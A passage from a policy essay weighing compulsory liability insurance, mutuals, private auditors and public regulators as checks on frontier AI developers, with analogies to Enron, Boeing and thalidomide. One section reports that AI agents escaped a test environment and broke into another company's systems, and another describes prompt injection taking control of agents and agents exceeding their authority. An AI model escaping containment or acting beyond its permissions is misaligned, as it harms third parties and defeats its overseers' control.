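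A small policy can also give false comfort, much as Andersen's approval did to Enron's directors. Insurers sell these policies to the major developers partly to reassure regulators and investors by showing that an outsider has examined the risk. But if a developer could cause $10 billion of harm, an insurer with a $50 million limit would pay only 0.5 percent of it and would have little reason to look for the most serious faults.

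### What a developer would owe

A liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes, so requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance does little unless the law makes them liable. If victims would seldom win in court, the insurer would have little reason to inspect the developer.

Developers mostly face the ordinary law of negligence and defective products. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, argues that this puts an impossible burden on victims, because the developer holds the evidence about how it designed and trained its model. It also complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that cannot test or repair the model.

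The company that uses an AI system may be easier to sue than the one that built it. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, the airline had to honour it. But developers face a growing risk of liability too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* mentions wrongful death suits over AI in 2025 and 2026. Section 230, a 1996 law, largely protects websites from liability for what their users post, but it may protect AI companies less because their models help create the content. Insurers that specialise in AI told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers could face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers gain when developers worry about liability, so their estimate may be too high.

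In July 2026 the institute published a model bill, a draft that legislators can adopt. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) explains that developers would be strictly liable for any catastrophic harm their models caused. The harm would count as catastrophic if, in one event or over twelve months, it did any of the following:

- killed at least 100 people
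- seriously injured at least 500 people
- significantly disrupted critical infrastructure
- caused at least $1 billion of property damage

The bill would apply only to general-purpose models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train and are powerful enough to cause such harm. If several frontier developers had a part in a model, a victim could collect the full damages from any of them. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own. Businesses that merely use the model would be exempt, and any contract requiring them to cover the developer's liability would be void. A developer that published a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run or modify it, would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

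Victims would no longer have to prove carelessness under the bill, which is probably the hardest thing for them to do. But the bill applies only above a sharp threshold, so if an accident killed 99 people and caused none of the other listed harms, their families would still have to sue under existing law. A developer would owe nothing under the bill for a near miss, whereas Weil would use punitive damages for smaller accidents to make developers pay for the risk of larger ones.

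The institute's summary also does not mention a duty to insure. Without one, a developer with few assets could still risk a catastrophe and go bankrupt if it happened. An insurance mandate would help, and strict liability would make the insurer more likely to have to pay.

Even this bill might not cover every catastrophe. Trout doubts that courts would hold developers liable for many of the harms that could arise when large numbers of AI agents interact, because the cause would be too hard to trace. Yet he wants developers to insure against these harms. Unless the law changed, an insurer could include them in a policy at little cost, because it would seldom have to pay.

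Insurers might also lobby against stricter liability once they had to cover it. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, and that courts tend to award higher damages when a defendant is insured. He also cites a study that found surprisingly little evidence that insurers influenced the American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s. This is somewhat reassuring, but an AI insurance mandate would also give wealthy developers a reason to lobby alongside the insurers.

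### Two insurance mandates

Trout compares two ways of requiring AI companies to insure.

| | Broad and shallow mandate | Narrow and deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| What the policy covers | Many kinds of harm, with exclusions allowed | Named catastrophes, with no exclusions for them |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
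| Who can provide the cover | Almost any insurer, including a captive | Insurers with a strong financial rating, but no pure captives |

Trout expects the broad mandate to achieve very little. Several specialist insurers would compete to sell the cover, and most would start with rough prices and correct them as claims came in. This way of setting prices works for false refunds but not for a catastrophe that may happen once in a century. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and the largest developers would insure themselves through their own captives. The cheapest insurers might also take on more risk than they could pay for.

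The narrow mandate would make insurers cover the harms they usually exclude, such as attacks on infrastructure or the release of a biological weapon. Trout would require insurers to have a rating of about A or better from AM Best, an agency that judges whether insurers can pay their claims. He thinks this would help them resist pressure from developers to charge too little.

Trout also wants insurers to search systematically for new dangers. He looked at cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism, and found that insurers had priced known risks fairly well, even if the figures were uncertain, and that their worst losses came from dangers they had not considered.

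The main difficulty is finding insurers willing to sell the coverage. Trout concluded from conversations with insurers that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of coverage, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for typical cyber insurance. He expects the market to fail for coverage much above $500 million.

Insurers have almost no past losses or court decisions to base a price on, and only a handful of customers to share the risk. But they have the money for large policies. Trout estimates that some large companies already have as much as $20 billion of cover in total, and American property and liability insurers had about $1.1 trillion of capital to absorb losses. Anthropic's warning that the industry might lack capacity is therefore plausible for a $1 trillion disaster, but not for a $2 billion policy, which insurers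 could afford but are unwilling to sell.

Trout would prefer developers to form a mutual. If five developers shared a $2 billion loss equally, each would pay $400 million, so each would have a reason to watch the others. The mutual could borrow its members' engineers to assess the risks, and cover should cost less because any profit would be returned to members. But if one flaw caused a $2 billion loss at all five developers, each would have to pay $2 billion, the same as without a mutual.

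The critics of private gatekeepers would object that developers would own the insurer meant to restrain them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author is Trout, describes such a mutual as a group captive but argues that it would be independent enough of any single member to check the industry. That argument is reasonable if one member is more reckless than the rest, but less convincing if all five want to release models quickly, because then none of them gains from a strict inspector.

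Trout proposes that if developers do not form a mutual, the government should require insurers to form a joint underwriting association, a pool that shares the risk. He expects the pool to charge more than a mutual and do less to prevent accidents, and he sees the threat of it partly as a way to make developers cooperate. A mutual would understand the technology better, but the pool would have less reason to please developers, because they would not own it and could not leave it for another insurer.

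### Price, conditions or refusal

A premium of 10 percent on a $2 billion limit would be $200 million a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Bloomberg figures cited by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At that rate, the premium would be 0.3 percent of annual revenue, or slightly more than one day's revenue. It would have been more than 4 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion.

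A premium of 0.3 percent of revenue would not force Anthropic to stop any of its work. At the same rate, the premium would reach 10 percent of revenue only if the policy limit were about $67 billion, more than three times the most that Trout thinks any company can buy. The leading developers could easily afford insurance at the limits insurers might accept, whereas Joy expected insurance to make the most dangerous work too expensive. Smaller developers might not be able to afford that much cover, and Trout suggests that they could carry less.

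A discount for safer work might have more effect than the premium itself, but it would seldom get a developer to do more than buy equipment. Suppose the insurer halves the premium for a developer that installs a $20 million security system. The developer saves $100 million a year, so it will install the system. The same discount might not persuade a developer to delay a new model by a month to test it. Anthropic takes in about $5.6 billion a month, so if the delay cost it even 2 percent of one month's revenue, or $112 million, it would lose less money by paying the full premium.

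The insurer would also have to know which developer was safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that it could, given the record of cyber insurance. Trout replies that even a crude premium based on a developer's size would discourage the developer from doing too much risky work. That is true in principle, but a charge of 0.3 percent of revenue would have very little effect.

A $2 billion insurance policy would do little to solve the judgment-proof problem for a company as rich as Anthropic. According to thezvi, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, although it had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. It could pay for a $2 billion accident itself, so it already has a reason to prevent one, and insurance would weaken that reason unless the insurer checked its work. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, the policy would hardly change the company's incentives, because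 in Shavell's model it would take care as if it could lose $133 billion instead of $131 billion.

Trout accepts that insurers would do little about this problem at the largest developers. He puts more weight on the race for customers, overconfident founders and developers' tendency to underspend on safety research that rivals can copy. The case for his mandate therefore depends mainly on what the insurer makes developers do.

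Conditions on coverage could influence developers much more than discounts. Some cyber insurers refuse to cover a company unless its staff use a second proof of identity when they log in. Trout suggests that an AI insurer could similarly require protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of an AI agent. If insurance were mandatory, a developer that did not meet the condition would lose its cover and have to stop work, so it would risk its entire revenue rather than a $100 million discount.

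An insurer might even require a developer to delay a model. Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026 and asked for mandatory checks on AI. A developer can evidently bear some delay, but it would probably accept an insurer's demand for one only if the insurer could really withdraw its cover.

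Trout proposes a mutual or a pool so that a shortage of insurance does not stop AI development. But if a compulsory pool had to insure every developer on some terms, it could not refuse even the most dangerous project. If it could refuse, its managers would have to be willing to shut down a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. The rating agencies put off a similar decision about Enron until four days before it went bankrupt. A mandate would need to give the pool a clear power to refuse, and perhaps let it suspend one project rather than the whole company, which would be an easier decision.

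Many people who now want more AI insurance do not want it to restrain developers in this way. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes policies to build an insurance market that would speed up the use of AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* likewise presents insurance as a way to give businesses the confidence to use AI agents, although it also calls for insurers to make the agents safer. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act for a similar reason, to get nuclear reactors built. A government with that aim would be unlikely to welcome an insurer that refused to cover a leading developer.

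### After AI agents broke into other companies

In July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An insurer of AI developers might want to prevent such accidents, but existing policies would not necessarily require OpenAI's insurers to pay for this one.

*When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, explains that the victim of an attack by AI agents may be better insured than the agents' developer. A typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access to the policyholder's systems, whether the intruder is a person or a program. The developer's cyber policy does not automatically cover an attack on somebody else. Its professional liability policy might, but the victim would generally have to claim that the developer had done something wrong.

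The victim's insurer would therefore often pay first. To recover the money from the developer, it would have to show that the developer was liable. If it could not, it would bear the cost of the developer's mistakes, even though it has no right to inspect the developer's laboratory.

The insurance industry disagreed about how to respond to the incidents. The Insurance Services Office was considering further exclusions for AI agents. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in the autumn to warn that AI exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it would advise its clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. The critics' argument about Enron relied on this kind of pressure, where customers threaten to leave a gatekeeper that is too strict. But Marsh was asking for wider cover, not weaker safety checks, and it accepted that agents posed some new risks that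 insurers and their customers would have to manage together.

Other insurers saw a chance to sell new coverage. Cowbell announced a policy, available from January 2027, for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents (National Law Review, *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*). It would cover losses when an agent exceeds its authority or acts without the required approval. That could help a shop whose agent misdirects a payment, but the policy is not meant for the developer of the underlying model.

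The Wall Street Journal's account mentions no insurer that made a developer change how it tested its agents. Most insurers had never agreed to cover the largest risks, so they had little at stake and little reason to demand such changes. The account therefore doesn't show that insurers gave in to developers as Andersen gave in to Enron, or support the claim that insurers would restrain developers better than regulators.

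David Sacks, an investor on a White House AI task force, suggested that existing directors and officers (D&O) insurance could put some pressure on developers. Several companies had signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, and he said an insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover a company's directors because of a safety problem that someone had reported under it. Directors would then have a reason to fix reported problems, but also to discourage employees from reporting them.

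## Whether public regulators do better, alone or alongside insurers

Joy wanted insurers to take over work that governments do now, so the weaknesses of insurers count against his plan only if officials would do better. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared two ways of controlling accidents: making people pay for harm afterwards, and regulating their safety beforehand. He thought the choice should depend on four things:

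- whether the authorities or the people running the risk know more about it
- whether those people could pay for all the harm
- whether they might never face a lawsuit
- how much each system costs to run

Liability suits most everyday accidents. A restaurant owner knows more than an official about how often her floor is wet, she can pay for a customer's broken wrist, and the customer knows where he slipped. Shavell (2012) argued in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that negligence liability is also cheaper to enforce than regulation, because a court examines someone's precautions only after an accident. If each of 100,000 restaurants had a one in 1,000 chance of a serious fall each year, inspecting them all at $500 each would cost a regulator $50 million. About 100 cases would go to court, and at $50,000 each they would cost $5 million.

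### The four tests and a possible catastrophe

The tests about payment and lawsuits count strongly against relying on liability for a technology that could cause a catastrophe. A laboratory that started a pandemic couldn't pay for the damage, and victims might never be able to prove where the virus came from. An insurance mandate would cover damages up to the policy limit, but it wouldn't help victims trace the harm, and an insurer has little reason to prevent harm that nobody can trace. A safety rule applies to the laboratory whether or not it could pay for the harm or anyone could trace the harm to it.

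The cost of inspection matters much less here. Inspecting five laboratories at $2 million each would cost $10 million a year. If each laboratory had a one in 1,000 chance each year of doing $100 billion of damage, the expected harm would be $500 million a year, so the inspections would pay for themselves if they cut that harm by 2 percent. Because the first accident may be the disaster, an insurer would also have to inspect beforehand, which would remove most of liability's cost advantage.

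It is harder to judge whether insurers or regulators have the advantage in knowledge. Liability works well when a firm knows its own business, but an insurer, like a government official, is an outsider and has to get that knowledge from the firm. Trout accepts that nearly all expertise on frontier AI is inside the industry, but points out that a government agency would struggle with this too.

He does have one case in which insurers may have judged a rare risk better than the government. A 1981 study inferred from the premiums of American nuclear insurers that they put the chance of serious core damage at about one in 400 for each reactor each year. The Rasmussen Report, which the government had commissioned, put it at one in 20,000. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 made the insurers' figure look more realistic. But at one in 400, a fleet of a hundred reactors would have a case of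 serious core damage about every four years, and American power reactors had no further meltdowns in the decades that followed. Plants became safer after 1979, which explains some of the gap. Insurers also charge extra when they are unsure of a risk, so the premiums may not reflect their actual estimate.

Shavell concluded that serious hazards to health and the environment should be regulated directly, but that firms should still be liable for them. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), he found that either system can work better than the other, because regulators know too little about risks and firms may escape paying for harm. He also found that using both is generally better than using one.

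Suppose a regulator can't tell which of ten laboratories handle the most dangerous viruses. It can order all ten to install a $2 million air filter. A $20 million containment system is worth having at only two of them, so ordering it everywhere would waste $160 million. Liability can get those two to install the system if they have enough money or insurance at stake. The filter requirement ensures that a laboratory with nothing to lose at least has the filter.

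### Regulators that failed

Regulators sometimes fail to use the powers they have. After Enron collapsed, the staff of a Senate committee found that the SEC had not fully reviewed any of the company's annual reports since 1997. Nobody at the SEC lost money over the missed reviews. Enron's insurers did have money at stake, but they too seem to have believed the false accounts.

The Minerals Management Service regulated American offshore drilling and also collected the government's revenue from it. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers. The presidential commission on the disaster concluded that the agency's interest in revenue had undermined its work on safety, and that its staff lacked the training and resources to oversee deepwater wells. Such an agency has money at stake, but it gains when drilling goes ahead.

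The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX airliner. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee found in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about a flight-control system that pushed the planes' noses down, and that the FAA's reliance on Boeing staff had created conflicts of interest. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. The FAA had the information and the legal power to act, so its failure resembles Andersen's.

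These cases do not show that insurers would have done better. Boeing and the airlines carried liability insurance, but the MAX kept flying between the two crashes. BP, the main owner of the Deepwater Horizon well, largely insured itself through a captive (an insurer it owned), so outside insurers had little reason to inspect the well on BP's behalf. A mandate of the kind Trout wants would have barred that arrangement.

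Officials also have powers that insurers lack. After the second crash, the FAA grounded every 737 MAX in the country. The SEC can subpoena documents that a firm might otherwise destroy, as it did with Andersen's. An insurer can make access to documents a condition of cover, but it has no power over a firm that isn't its customer. If insurance were mandatory, an insurer could stop a firm from operating by refusing to cover it, but only if no other insurer agreed to.

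A regulator can also act on harm that nobody can sue for, although it may do so badly. Trout concedes that insurers will always struggle with harm that is spread thinly or has no clear culprit. His example is the slow decline of American newsrooms, to which social media algorithms contributed along with many other things. No court could say who owes damages for that, so no insurer would charge for it.

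### An actuary in place of the drug regulator

Joy's example was a new drug, which he thought an insurer's actuary could approve instead of a regulator. The best-known success of drug regulation is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) handling of thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries gave to pregnant women from the late 1950s. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking the company that wanted to sell it for better evidence of safety, and it never went on general sale in the United States as a sedative.

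An actuary might have asked for the same evidence, but would have had no earlier claims to suggest a problem. The likely payments were also small compared with the harm. In West Germany and Britain, the main settlements with families came about a decade after the makers withdrew thalidomide. An insurer forecasting its claims in 1960 would probably have guessed too low.

In 1962, partly because of thalidomide, Congress required manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective, not only safe. An insurer would care much less about whether a drug works. A sugar pill sold as a cancer cure poisons nobody, so it would be cheap to insure, even though patients might take it instead of a treatment that could save them.

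The approval system also delays useful drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the new rules had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching Americans, and that patients had lost more than they gained. Other economists attributed less of the fall to the rules, since fewer new drugs were appearing in other countries too. But officials do have a reason to be slow, because the public blames them for approving a harmful drug and hardly notices the patients who died waiting for a good one.

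Charging a premium can avoid some of this delay. Suppose a drug would save 10,000 people and kill 100, and courts would award $5 million for each death. The insurer would expect to pay $500 million, and a manufacturer that earned more than that from the drug could pay the premium and start selling. But if the drug were a cheap vaccine that earned $200 million, the manufacturer would drop it, even though it would save a hundred times as many people as it killed.

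In the United States in the 1980s, lawsuits over a whooping cough vaccine made liability so expensive that several manufacturers stopped making the vaccine. In 1986 Congress set up a public scheme to compensate people injured by vaccines. A tax on each dose now funds it.

Drugs are an odd example for Joy's plan, because Trout and Shavell both expect compulsory insurance to help least when the victims are the firm's own customers. Liability is still useful after regulators approve a drug. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and Merck withdrew it five years later because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck then agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle patients' claims.

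Some economists would let approval replace part of this liability. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that courts make mistakes and that fear of a wrong verdict deters firms from useful work. If an activity is worth more to society than to the firm doing it, they think the state may do better to set safety standards in advance. Firms that met the standards would pay smaller damages, or in some situations none. This argument fits the vaccine well, but it fits poorly if, as Joy feared, a firm working on a potentially catastrophic technology gains more from the work than society does.

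### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a mixture of public and private regulation in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. AI developers would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would check their results and could take away their licences.

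This would spare officials from working out how to make AI safe, but they would still have to judge whether a private regulator was succeeding. If one regulator's customers had twice as many common accidents as another's, officials would see it within a year or two. But a good regulator and a bad one would probably both go decades without a rare catastrophe, so officials couldn't tell them apart by their records. They would have to test the models or inspect the regulators' work, and for that they would need much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

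The threat of losing a licence may not be enough either. Andersen needed licences to practise accounting and still gave in to Enron. And a private regulator, unlike an insurer, would not have to pay for an accident it failed to prevent. Trout thinks schemes like this one needlessly recreate what insurance already offers, since it is a mature industry that governments know how to supervise. He admits that he has not compared insurance in depth with these schemes or with direct state supervision.

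The policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify AI developers. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

Suppose misuse has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm for which the developer would be liable. Protection from that liability is then worth up to $10 million a year, so the developer would accept a standard that cost it $5 million. Once certified, it would gain little by doing more than the standard required. Insurers would have no reason to press for more, because they would have no claims to pay. A government could not easily combine Ball's plan with an insurance mandate for the same harm. The plan would also depend heavily on the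 private body setting the right standard.

### Who hires the auditor of an AI developer

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent safety audits of large AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that annual audits start in 2028. They apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train. California and New York have similar rules on safety plans and incident reports, but neither required an audit when Illinois acted, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

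In Illinois, the developer hires and pays its auditor, as Enron did with Andersen, but the state removes some of the pressures that Andersen was under. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reports that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, which cannot depend on the audit's result. A developer therefore can't reward a lenient auditor with consulting work. The developer must also give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

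The auditor's report must explain every way the developer has broken the law. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. By contrast, the partners at Andersen, Enron's auditor, kept their doubts about the company to themselves.

The fee is still a problem because the developer pays it and can look for another auditor the next year if it dislikes a report. Only a handful of companies are large enough to need an auditor, so a specialist could hardly afford to lose any of them. After Enron, Congress also set up a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Levi and colleagues describe penalties for developers in Illinois but mention none for a careless auditor.

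The auditor also has much less power than the insurer in Joy's plan. Each developer writes its own safety plan, including the thresholds for treating a model as dangerous. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and has the internal controls to do so. An auditor could honestly pass a developer that had followed a weak plan.

A bad report does not shut the developer down either. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $3 million of revenue about every 24 minutes. Because a bad report can do so little harm, the developer has less reason to pressure the auditor, but the audit also gives it less reason to be careful, unless it fears the publicity.

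AI companies had some influence on these rules. The X Radio reported that lawmakers clarified the auditors' qualifications and the content of the audits in response to concerns from Anthropic and the state's emergency agency, among others. Because the agency also had concerns, the changes were not necessarily a favour to developers. Another amendment made clear that private citizens cannot sue under the act, so the act does not directly add to what a liability insurer would have to pay.

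Illinois could make the auditors more independent fairly easily. The act already lets the state charge large developers for the cost of administering it, and lawmakers could extend that charge to pay for auditors assigned by the state. Some evidence for this approach comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their work. The auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less.

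The voluntary agreement on internal controls that several AI companies signed in 2026 protects the public less than the Illinois act, because a company that ignored the agreement would not be breaking any law.

### Whether insurance weakens public regulation

If insurers inspected AI developers, a legislature might see little reason to hire its own engineers. The state would then have trouble telling whether the insurers were doing their job. Trout takes this worry seriously but argues that private and public regulation can help each other. The threat of government action can keep private regulators strict, and insurers and officials can pool incident reports. Insurers can also try out safety measures that the state later requires, as happened with airbags.

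The threat of government action works only if the state has kept enough expertise to carry it out, and the critics doubt that it has. A regulator can come to depend on those it delegates its work to, as the FAA did with Boeing. American nuclear power is a more encouraging example, because a federal regulator kept licensing reactors and setting standards while the insurers did their own inspections.

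Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, noted that the European Commission had dropped a planned directive on AI liability while insurers were seeking permission to limit their cover for AI. She thinks the insurers' reluctance may push companies to adopt stronger safety standards, as it did in cyber insurance, but that insurers cannot entirely replace regulators. Kai Zenner, an aide in the European Parliament who had supported the directive, warned that relying on insurers could hurt small European companies, which might give up using AI if they couldn't afford the cover. The directive was meant to make it easier for victims to win compensation, so dropping it may also have weakened insurers' motive to demand safer AI.
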